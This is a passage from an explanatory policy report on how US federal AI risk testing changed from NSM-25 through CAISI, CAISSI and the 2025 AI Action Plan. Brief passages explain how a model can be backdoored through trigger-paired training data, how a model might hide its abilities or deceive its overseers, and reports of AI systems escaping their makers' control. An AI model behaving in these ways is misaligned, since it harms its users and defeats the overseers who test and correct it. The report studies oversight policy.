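AISI had also already begun work on its guidance for developers, as NIST had published a first draft on managing misuse risks in July 2024, three months before NSM-25. AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it a way to find two models to test. In April 2025, WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) noted that some AI companies were asking the new administration to preserve AISI so that it could continue third-party testing.

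It is harder to tell whether agencies met the other deadlines. Section 3.3 didn't require them to publish the annual reports or the biological and chemical roadmap, and much of the testing was classified.

### How NSPM-11 replaced it

Trump ended NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with one sentence in NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" the memorandum "and associated guidance". By then, the deadline for every dated task in section 3.3 had passed, the last of them seven weeks earlier. The rescission ended the continuing work: AISI's role as the main contact for developers, the duty to share test results, the annual reports, and the instruction to maintain a permanent testing capability.

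The published text of NSPM-11 contains no duty to test commercial models for dangerous capabilities. Several of its provisions do concern testing:

| Section of NSPM-11 | What it provides for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c) | Testing of the AI that national security agencies adopt | Making sure their systems are secure and work properly |
| 4(b) | Plans for an AI test range, if funds are available | Trying out national security uses |
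| 4(c) | Partnerships with "willing" companies, which may include joint red-teaming | Protecting advanced American AI |
| 5(f) | Standard testing methods, due by 3 October 2026 | Checking AI used for national security |

Section 4(c) comes closest. Joint red-teaming could reveal that a company's model is good at designing weapons, but the exercises are optional for both sides, and their stated purpose is to secure the technology. One threat Trump had in mind was "distillation", which means training a copycat model on another model's answers. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* linked this to White House allegations that Chinese labs had sent millions of queries to American models.

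The published text does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the Department of Commerce, or CAISI. Trump ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days, that could contain testing duties.

NSPM-11 leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact, so CAISI can still test models under voluntary agreements. Three days earlier, Trump's Executive Order 14409 had set up a separate voluntary process for models with strong hacking abilities. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* warns that this process could confuse companies, because CAISI had previously led such work. NSPM-11's published text includes no equivalent process for biological and chemical weapons.

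### The case for replacing it

The Trump White House argued that Biden's approach had slowed the military's use of AI. The fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 "outdated" and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single vendors. The directive itself, NSPM-11, blames "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations. It tells agencies to adopt advanced models quickly from several suppliers and to ensure that no company can disable a system troops rely on.

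Much of this stemmed from a dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use them in any way the Pentagon considered lawful, according to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Anthropic's Claude had been the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. The White House therefore had reason to worry about depending on one supplier.

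It is less clear that NSM-25 was to blame. Biden had told officials to recommend purchasing rules that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" and help inexperienced companies compete. Some safeguards in the separate framework may well have slowed agencies down, but that is not an argument against section 3.3. Biden had explicitly excluded AISI from evaluating AI for the government's own national security uses, so the military did not have to wait for AISI's tests of commercial models. Neither NSPM-11 nor the fact sheet explains why those tests should end.

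Some experts thought the change was smaller than the White House suggested. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, contains separate assessments by Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write Biden's policies, found "more continuity than change" for national security agencies, particularly on keeping human commanders accountable. Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, argued that the government needed contracts and its own tests to manage technology it could not build itself.

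Under NSM-25, agencies were already responsible for testing the AI they used, although Nguyen described the new approach as replacing voluntary tests through NIST with in-house testing. In-house testing can show whether a model is reliable enough for an intelligence analyst, for example, without showing whether the public version would help a terrorist make a pathogen. NSPM-11 kept the testing of models for agency use but dropped the instruction to test for dangers from public versions.

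### The case against

Critics of NSPM-11 focused mostly on the government's own use of AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that Trump had removed the framework's banned uses and minimum safeguards without replacing them with anything similar. Trump ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, so the gap could have been temporary, but he left most of the policy's contents to officials. EPIC also pointed out that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although many non-citizens in the United States have these rights too.

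NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Small Wars Journal described these prohibitions as some of the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US AI policy, but noted that they came with no dedicated oversight or reporting requirement. They also apply only to government use of AI. NSPM-11 has no counterpart to NSM-25's guidance on harassment and impersonation, which covered what anyone might do with a commercial model.

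Jack Shanahan, the founder of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, saw no dramatic break with NSM-25 and approved of NSPM-11's emphasis on testing. But speaking about military systems, he told Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". For commercial models, the risk is that a company releases one with dangerous abilities that government specialists could have found beforehand. NSM-25 could not prevent that either, since any company could decline a test, but it required agencies to be ready to test models from companies that accepted.

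## What changed when the AI Safety Institute was renamed?

AISI, the body Biden chose to run those voluntary tests, was less than a year old when he signed NSM-25. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden issued Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST by its own decision. The order doesn't mention it, and Congress didn't create it, so it survived the order's revocation in January 2025, and a commerce secretary could later change its name and mission with a press release.

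AISI's original mission was broader than national security. Commerce wanted it to help write standards for testing advanced models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to study new risks. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that it would work on reducing the risks of models, with a focus on watermarking, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Watermarking puts a hidden signal in AI-generated content so that people can identify it. AISI also worked with allied governments, and in November 2024 it hosted the first meeting, in San Francisco, of an international network of similar institutes.

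### Signals in early 2025

Kelly left in early February 2025. A few days later, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) noted that AISI had no part in the summit. Later that month, several outlets reported plans to dismiss hundreds of recently hired NIST staff. The plans particularly threatened AISI, which was so new that many of its staff were recent hires.

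In March, Wired reported that NIST had changed the agreements that outside researchers sign to work with AISI. In the new version, NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also removed work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from, which was close to what Kelly had emphasised a year earlier.

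None of this showed that the administration wanted to stop testing models for dangerous capabilities. Vance was mainly attacking regulation, which AISI had no power to impose. The revised agreements covered outside researchers' projects rather than AISI's own tests of companies' models.

Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, while keeping most of its work. The British government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but the institute continued to research how AI systems might escape human control.

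As late as 29 May 2025, the administration planned to rename the American body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to two sources who spoke to Axios. One had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Five days later, Lutnick announced a name without "safety". The sources may have had an outdated draft, but if they were right, officials removed the word after sketching out the body's duties, so the new name is weak evidence about what they wanted the staff to do.

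### Lutnick's six duties

Lutnick gave CAISI six duties in the U.S. Department of Commerce statement of 3 June 2025. Some closely resemble AISI's earlier work, while others are new.

| CAISI's duty | Closest AISI counterpart | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards | Guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks | Security replaces safety; no mention of harassment or impersonation |
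| Make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Voluntary testing before and after release | System autonomy and civil rights no longer named |
| Assess American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign systems and international competition | None in section 3.3 of NSM-25 | New |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI | None in section 3.3 of NSM-25 | New |
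| Work with defence, energy, homeland security, science and intelligence officials on evaluations | The TRAINS group and the sharing of test results under NSM-25 | Little change |
| Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and promote US dominance of AI standards | Cooperation with allied governments and their institutes | From shared methods to advocacy |

Lutnick kept AISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government but changed the purpose of that contact. Under NSM-25, AISI was to arrange tests of models' "safety, security, and trustworthiness", whereas CAISI was to work on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. The word "safety" appears in Lutnick's statement only in the institute's old name.

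This changes more than the tone, because security usually involves an adversary, such as a spy stealing a model's weights or a terrorist asking the model for help. Safety also covers unintended harm, such as a medical chatbot recommending a fatal dose by mistake. CAISI could still have studied such mistakes, but its six duties did not specifically include them.

Of CAISI's duties, testing is the closest to NSM-25. Lutnick kept Commerce in the lead on unclassified tests and kept participation voluntary for companies. He didn't specify whether CAISI should test models before or after release, whereas Biden had asked for both. This may not have mattered much in practice, because AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic already provided for access before release.

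Three of the six duties are mainly about other countries. Some of that work concerns danger, such as checking foreign models for hidden flaws. But measuring the state of international AI competition gives officials information for trade and industrial policy, and doesn't identify a danger from any particular model. It also gives a small testing office more work, and the statement doesn't mention extra money or staff.

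CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation could also conflict with its testing. Suppose it found that an American model was unusually good at designing pathogens. A foreign government could cite that finding as a reason to regulate the model, while CAISI would have to argue against regulation it considered unnecessary. CAISI could do both jobs honestly, since a proposed rule can be bad even if the model is dangerous, but it would have a reason to be careful about what it published.

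Lutnick justified the changes by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He didn't identify any such standards, and AISI had never had the power to impose them. In the same statement, he said commercial AI would remain secure by "our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025), writing the next day in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. He thought the administration was still committed to AI standards but had shifted its emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

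### The item that disappeared

In NSM-25, Biden directed AISI to assess risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy. Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" were "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", the same terms in the same order but without system autonomy. Whoever drafted the statement was probably working from NSM-25 or something based on it, so the omission was probably deliberate.

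| Subject | AISI under NSM-25 (2024) | CAISI statement (2025) | CAISSI page (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Named | Named | Named |
| Biosecurity | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| System autonomy | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Nuclear risk | Left to Energy | Not named | Not named |
| Civil rights and privacy | Where appropriate | Not named | Not named |
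| Backdoors in adversaries' AI | Not named | Named | Named |

System autonomy was the only named item that wasn't mainly about people using AI as a weapon. Lutnick also left out the two autonomy tests in AISI's first assignment under NSM-25.

The June 2025 statement doesn't mention nuclear risk, but this doesn't indicate a lower priority, because Biden had already left that risk to the Department of Energy. Lutnick named Energy among the departments that CAISI would work with to develop and conduct evaluations.

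Lutnick didn't forbid tests of autonomy. He introduced his examples with "such as", and he told CAISI to "focus" on demonstrable risks, which doesn't rule out studying others. But "demonstrable" may set a higher bar for a danger that, in 2025, researchers had seen mostly in experiments. Officials could have used the statement to justify either testing for autonomy or declining to.

NSM-25 was still in force, and a commerce secretary can't repeal a presidential directive. CAISI therefore had two lists of risks for a year, and only Biden's included system autonomy. Its staff could have followed both, but they had good reason to pay more attention to Lutnick's because he was their current boss. In June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25, which removed the last presidential instruction for the centre to assess system autonomy.

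### Did the mission narrow?

Reporters and policy groups disagreed about how much had changed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) called the renaming a pivot "toward national security and deregulation". Robertson's *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, in The Verge, also described a shift away from overall safety. The best evidence for this reading is that the duties Lutnick gave CAISI omit AISI's responsibilities for guidance on harassment and impersonation, and for considering privacy and discrimination in tests where appropriate.

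Others saw mostly the same organisation under a new name. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said its primary role "appears to be more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models, write guidance and make voluntary agreements with companies. It described the renaming as one of several cases in which Trump's officials had criticised Biden's approach to AI but kept much of the work. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission". MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, noted that the new name dropped "safety" but took Lutnick to mean that he would not abandon safety concerns.

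These judgements were all early and based largely on one press release, so they reflect what Lutnick promised rather than what CAISI went on to do. The TRAINS testing group kept growing under CAISI, which supports the continuity view on at least one point.

Part of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Compared with Kelly's description of AISI in early 2024, the change is large, because watermarking was central to that description and isn't among CAISI's duties. Compared with NSM-25, the change is much smaller, because Biden had already put national security first in AISI's testing and given civil rights a lower status. By that comparison, system autonomy is the main danger from advanced models that was dropped.

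Lutnick's statement largely confirms Shaw's prediction that the provisions on bias would go first and most of the safety testing might survive. Shaw reasoned that voluntary tests for national security risks were more likely to last, but that doesn't explain why system autonomy was dropped, because such tests covered it too.

The list of named dangers therefore narrowed, but the organisation and its methods stayed the same. CAISI's overall workload probably didn't shrink, because Lutnick added so much work on foreign AI.

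### Backdoors and the word "misuse"

The change was only partly a move from safety to misuse. Lutnick's three examples fit that description reasonably well, since someone might ask a model to find flaws in a bank's software or to help make a nerve agent, but his instruction to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI does not.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it encounters a particular trigger. A developer can plant one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with a harmful response. For example, a foreign coding assistant could write secure software for most customers but add a subtle flaw whenever a prompt mentions an American defence contractor. Ordinary tests would probably miss the flaw unless they included the trigger.

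The contractor's engineer who uses this assistant is a victim, not a misuser, because the harm comes from the model doing something the engineer never requested. The same is true of "malign foreign influence" if, for example, a chatbot slants its answers about Taiwan to suit the Chinese government. In both cases a person is still to blame, but it is the developer or someone who tampered with the training, not the user.

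"Threats from adversaries" would therefore describe CAISI's named dangers better than "misuse". The phrase covers hackers, terrorists and foreign developers, but not a model that becomes deceptive because of an accident in training. The earlier category of system autonomy roughly covered such cases.

Work on backdoors could still help with the danger that Lutnick's statement leaves out. A tester looking for a backdoor has to find behaviour that a model doesn't show under normal testing, and a model hiding its abilities would pose a similar problem. However, Lutnick assigned the backdoor work only for adversaries' systems, so similar hidden behaviour in an American model would have to come under CAISI's other duties, such as improving the security of AI systems in general. The opening of the statement leaves room for this, since it refers to finding "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems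 from the United States as well as abroad.

### The second renaming

CAISI kept its new name for about 16 months. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably within the next two weeks. NIST last changed its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October.

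The stated reasons concern the term "super intelligence" rather than the centre. The Commerce Department says on its *Super Intelligence* page that the term better captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump gave a simpler explanation in early December: "It's not artificial, it's super." He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

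The order only partly explains the centre's new name. Replacing the term alone would have produced "Center for Super Intelligence Standards and Innovation", but officials also added "Advancing" and moved "Innovation" ahead of "Standards". These changes fit the priorities Lutnick announced in 2025, though the word order alone is weak evidence of what officials intended.

The new name could easily mislead. The order uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI", and the term covers ordinary commercial models too. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, as Giella explains, and many worries about losing control of AI concern such systems. The name might therefore suggest that the centre has taken up those worries. Some agencies have kept using the term "AI".

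The centre's duties hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six duties listed in June 2025, mostly with "SI" in place of "AI". It now refers to "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which may reflect a change in how NIST organises the work. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons are still the only examples of demonstrable risks. Officials didn't put system autonomy back, although they rewrote the page in a year when reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control had alarmed the public.

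### Who runs the centre

By late 2026, the centre's leadership was changing more than its written mission. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke published on 8 November, describes a small office without a permanent head. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then became acting director while still running NIST.

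The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and it has lost staff. The small budget doesn't necessarily mean the administration considers the dangers unimportant, since other agencies do the classified testing. But Lutnick gave the centre six broad duties, including following AI development around the world, and $10 million is a small budget for that work because AI specialists are expensive to hire.

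Control was also moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time the director was fired. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

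Four weeks later, the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. The two accounts are compatible, because an informal reporting line might have come before a formal move or replaced it. Neither account shows that the centre had legally left Commerce.

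Critics quoted by ABC News worried that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons, or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy. Others argued that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

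The centre has always had little formal independence. It belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, and Lutnick was able to rewrite its mission in a press release. It did have some practical distance from politics, because its staff worked in a technical agency known for measurement. The new arrangement reduces that distance. It also gives the National Cyber Director, whose job is to deal with hacking, a direct say over a centre that is supposed to cover biological and chemical weapons as well.

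The centre had stopped publishing its results by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why. Without those results, outsiders would find it harder to detect political interference.

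## Which dangers does the July 2025 AI Action Plan name, and how does its list compare?

Seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which lists more dangers than the statement did and puts CAISI in charge of testing for most of them. The plan covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, conventional explosives, hidden behaviour and propaganda in Chinese models, and accidents in which AI systems fail.

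These passages are a small part of the plan. R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 policy goals, and Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations. Most are about cutting regulation, building data centres and power supplies, and selling American AI abroad. Of the plan's 30 sections, only the last two, on national security risks in frontier models and on biosecurity, are mainly about AI helping attackers. About seven others cover protecting AI systems, understanding them, or responding to AI failures and AI-generated fakes.

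The introduction gives security more prominence than that count suggests. One of its three principles for the whole plan is that the government must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing AI. The other two are that AI should benefit American workers and be free of ideological bias. The introduction also calls Biden's actions on AI "dangerous", although the weapons and hacking risks the plan lists are close to those on Biden's list.

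### The list for frontier models

The AI Action Plan warns that leading models could soon create "novel national security risks". Its examples are cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosives (CBRNE) weapons, and it also lists "novel security vulnerabilities".

This passage is broader than what Lutnick announced in June. He told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks, while the passage covers risks that may not exist yet. Even if no current model could design a new nerve agent, CAISI could use the plan to justify preparing a test for it. The plan also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which Lutnick hadn't mentioned.

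Explosives are new to the list. The plan doesn't explain why it includes them, and it may simply use a standard homeland security abbreviation. But there is a reasonable case for including them. A bomb usually kills far fewer people than a pandemic could, but it is much easier to make, so a model that helped with bombs could be useful to many more attackers.

The phrase "novel security vulnerabilities" is harder to interpret because the plan doesn't define it. It could refer to flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, but the plan lists it separately from cyberattacks. R Street takes the section to cover vulnerabilities in the models themselves. That reading fits the rest of the plan, where the White House warns about data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model produce errors.

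The section makes four recommendations:

- CAISI should lead evaluations of frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", working with agencies that have expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks.
- CAISI should also lead assessments of the risks from adversaries' AI.
- Federal agencies should make it a priority to recruit leading AI researchers.
- CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions should build evaluations and keep them up to date.

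Companies are free to decline a partnership. The White House didn't specify how many models CAISI should test, by when, or whether to test them before release, all of which Biden had settled in NSM-25. The White House also didn't explain what should happen after a worrying result. CAISI could have filled these gaps by following NSM-25, which was still in force.

Biden left nuclear risk to the Department of Energy, while the plan puts CAISI in the lead for all CBRNE risks. CAISI would still have to rely on the department's classified knowledge.

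### American models as a preview

The White House gave a reason for testing that doesn't appear in section 3.3 of NSM-25. It argued that because America leads in AI, the risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Testing American models is therefore also a way to forecast what rivals' models will be able to do.

If CAISI finds that an American model can break into the software that hospitals use, the developer can train the model to refuse such requests, which may be enough to protect hospitals from that model. This training would not protect them from a Chinese model that gains the same ability a year later, and its developer may not cooperate with Washington. According to the preview argument, the government should use that year to get hospitals to fix their software. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy of the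 plan, Caleb Withers welcomed the plan's recognition that evaluations help to preview "the future security landscape more generally".

This changes how tests should be designed. A test of whether a product is safe to release should include the developer's protections, but a forecast of what an enemy could do should leave them out, because the enemy won't use them. A government that treats its findings as intelligence about future enemy weapons also has more reason to keep them secret, and may do so even when publication would help outside researchers.

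The argument depends on America staying ahead. Withers noted in the same document that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were already ahead of American ones in capability and use, though the best closed models were still American. The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If one company's model can help design a pathogen, a rival's model will probably be able to do so eventually. But if a model deceives its overseers because of a quirk of one company's training, that is weaker evidence about a model trained differently by someone else.

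In a section on AI adoption, the plan also recommends that intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI and White House offices jointly collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called this critical, recalling that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had surprised many policymakers in early 2025 even though some public sources had pointed out its importance months before. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a related gap because intelligence agencies usually look abroad, Commerce looks at home, and the government rarely combines their analyses.

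### Backdoors and party talking points

The plan's instructions on adversaries' AI closely follow Lutnick's. The White House merged his two duties on foreign systems into one recommendation and specified that the danger lay in the use of adversaries' AI "in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy". CAISI would therefore need to know which American companies were using Chinese models and what they were using them for.

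In the plan's section on free speech, the White House also said CAISI should study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish its evaluations where appropriate. A tester could ask a model about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre in English and in Chinese, and compare its answers with the party's position. The studies of Chinese models are the only evaluations of specific models that the plan suggests CAISI should publish, which makes sense if the aim is to discourage people from using them. CAISI later published several evaluations of Chinese models.

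Michael Depp of CNAS called the task "a great first step" and wanted the government to go further by supporting groups that retrain Chinese models to remove the propaganda and release the results. But a slanted answer about Taiwan is a very different problem from help making a nerve agent, and testing for both gives the same small staff more work.

### Accidents and unforeseen risks

Most of the dangers the plan names involve an enemy, but its section on incident response also covers unintended failures. The White House wanted agencies to prepare so that "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized". This preparation would apply to an AI system that shut down part of a power grid by mistake, as well as to one that a hacker had sabotaged.

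The plan's main proposals on sharing threat information and responding to incidents are:

| Proposal | Lead agency | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center | Homeland Security | Operators of critical infrastructure could share information on threats to AI security |
| Guidance on AI-specific weaknesses and threats | Homeland Security | Companies would get advice on fixing and responding to them |
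| Standards and equipment for response teams | NIST, including CAISI | Teams would be ready for AI incidents, with portable "fly-away kits" |
| Revised federal response playbooks | None named | Security chiefs would have to consult AI and privacy officials and CAISI |

Biden had also worried about AI failures in critical infrastructure. In Executive Order 14110, he created an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on them, including on incident response. The plan puts more emphasis on responding to failures, and doesn't repeat his push for mandatory guidelines for infrastructure owners.

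Janet Egan of CNAS compared AI with nuclear energy, where a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress, and was pleased to see the government preparing. Her colleague Morgan Peirce found the measures "welcome but insufficient" because they focused on sharing information. She wanted government and industry to plan and rehearse together before an attack. Christopher Covino of IAPS noted that the plan doesn't establish who would lead the federal response if an AI failure hit banks, hospitals and power companies at once. He proposed a dedicated group modelled on the one for major cyberattacks.

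The broadest danger the plan names is "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which the White House promised in the introduction to monitor. The phrase could cover almost anything, including an AI system escaping human control. But none of the recommendations assigns this monitoring to an agency. The closest is the instruction to keep national security evaluations up to date. In NSM-25, by contrast, Biden told AISI to test for "other risks identified by AISI", which made a specific office responsible for adding to the list.

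### What the plan removes

The White House recommended that NIST remove three subjects from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework: misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework predates Biden's 2023 order, and Congress had called for it in a law passed in 2020.

The recommendation doesn't quite match the framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework "does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation", so NIST has no references to either to delete.

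NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) does mention diversity in one category, Govern 3, which asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. This is mainly about the people who manage the risks, not harm to the public. The framework's executive summary separately warns that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and lists fairness among the features of trustworthy AI. NIST could delete Govern 3 and keep those warnings, or interpret the instruction broadly and remove them too.

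Similarly, the executive summary mentions risks to "the environment, and the planet" and discusses sustainability, but doesn't use the words "climate change". In August 2026, more than a year after the plan came out, NIST still described the revision as in progress, so it isn't yet clear how much NIST will remove.

The plan also recommends reviewing all Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure that none rely on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". This could matter more to consumers than the previous recommendation, because the commission enforces consumer protection law, which was Biden's main answer to AI-enabled fraud.

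The plan keeps some of Biden's wider concerns in a different form. It proposes a research hub at the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on jobs, and retraining for workers who lose theirs. It also calls malicious deepfakes a risk that "has become apparent to many Americans", but its new proposals are about fake evidence in court. NIST would consider writing a guideline for detecting such evidence, and the Department of Justice would advise agencies on how to handle it.

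The White House still worried about AI's influence on what people believe, but its focus was now on Communist Party propaganda in Chinese models and "top-down ideological bias" in the American models that agencies buy. Withers doubted that officials could easily test for such bias, because ideological bias is often a matter of opinion and a model can pick up political leanings from its training data without its developer intending it.

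### The four lists compared

In the table below, "assigned" means the document gives an agency a task concerning the danger, and "named" means it only mentions the danger. The NSM-25 column covers only section 3.3, on testing and managing the risks of AI.

| Danger | Order 14110 (2023) | NSM-25 (2024) | Commerce statement (June 2025) | AI Action Plan (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Assigned (Commerce) | Assigned (NSA, AISI) | Assigned (CAISI) | Assigned (CAISI) |
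| Biological weapons | Assigned (Energy, Homeland Security) | Assigned (AISI, Energy) | Assigned (CAISI) | Assigned (CAISI) |
| Chemical weapons | Assigned (Energy, Homeland Security) | Assigned (AISI, Energy) | Assigned (CAISI) | Assigned (CAISI) |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Assigned (Energy, Homeland Security) | Assigned (Energy) | Absent | Assigned (CAISI) |
| Explosives | Absent | Absent | Absent | Assigned (CAISI) |
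| AI acting outside human control | Named; assigned in part (Commerce) | Assigned (AISI) | Absent | Absent |
| Backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Absent | Absent | Assigned (CAISI) | Assigned (CAISI) |
| AI weaknesses in critical infrastructure | Assigned (Homeland Security) | Assigned (Homeland Security) | Absent | Assigned (Homeland Security) |
| Discrimination | Assigned (several agencies) | Assigned (AISI) | Absent | Absent |
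| Fake content | Assigned (Commerce) | Assigned (AISI) | Absent | Assigned (NIST, Justice) |
| Job losses | Assigned (Labor) | Absent | Absent | Assigned (Labor) |
| Unforeseen risks | Named | Assigned (AISI) | Absent | Named |

Hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons are the only dangers that all four documents from the two administrations assign to an agency. The main additions under Trump are explosives and risks from adversaries' AI, and the main removals are discrimination and AI acting outside human control. The plan includes a research programme on interpretability and control, but presents it as a way to make AI dependable enough for military use, not as a response to AI that might escape human control.

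The list was shortest in June 2025 and grew again seven weeks later. Lutnick's statement was about a single office, though, so he had no particular reason to mention jobs or court evidence. His omission of nuclear risk and human control is more informative, because both concern the kind of testing that CAISI does.

The word "assigned" also covers very different levels of commitment. In the hacking row, it covers both the 2023 legal duty on companies and the July 2025 recommendation, which has no deadline. The table doesn't show how much money or how many staff each danger received, or whether anyone did the work. It also leaves out the classified annex to NSM-25.

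### How analysts judged the plan

Specialists in AI security mostly liked these parts of the plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, puts the section on frontier models first. Bullock argues that both parties should want the government to have the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against such risks. The plan addresses personnel and expertise, but the frontier section proposes no new legal authority over developers. Bullock also praises the incident response measures for making the country more resilient without directly burdening innovation.

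Withers was relieved about CAISI, whose survival under Trump had been uncertain. He hoped its central role in the plan would help it attract talent and work with industry. Researchers at IAPS counted 17 mentions of the centre in the plan, but warned that Congress hadn't established it in law and that it needed adequate resources. The staff losses and leadership changes that followed justified their caution.

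Jenny Marron, also of IAPS, noted that the three executive orders accompanying the plan only promoted AI. She asked whether the security measures would get orders too, since agencies with shrinking budgets would have to choose what to work on. More than ten months later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which addressed hacking.

Her colleague Oscar Delaney objected that under the plan, the government would monitor foreign developers but ask for little transparency from American ones. This is a serious problem for the White House's own reasoning. If the best American models show what rivals will later have, the most informative ones are probably those that companies still use only internally, and the plan gives the government no right to examine them. As a partial remedy, CNAS (2025) recommended in November that officials prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case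 the voluntary approach proved inadequate.

Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS thought the focus on beating China downplayed the danger that "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's control" pose to both countries. They suggested that the two governments might need to agree on some shared limits. The plan has no such proposal because the White House wanted to work with allies against China.

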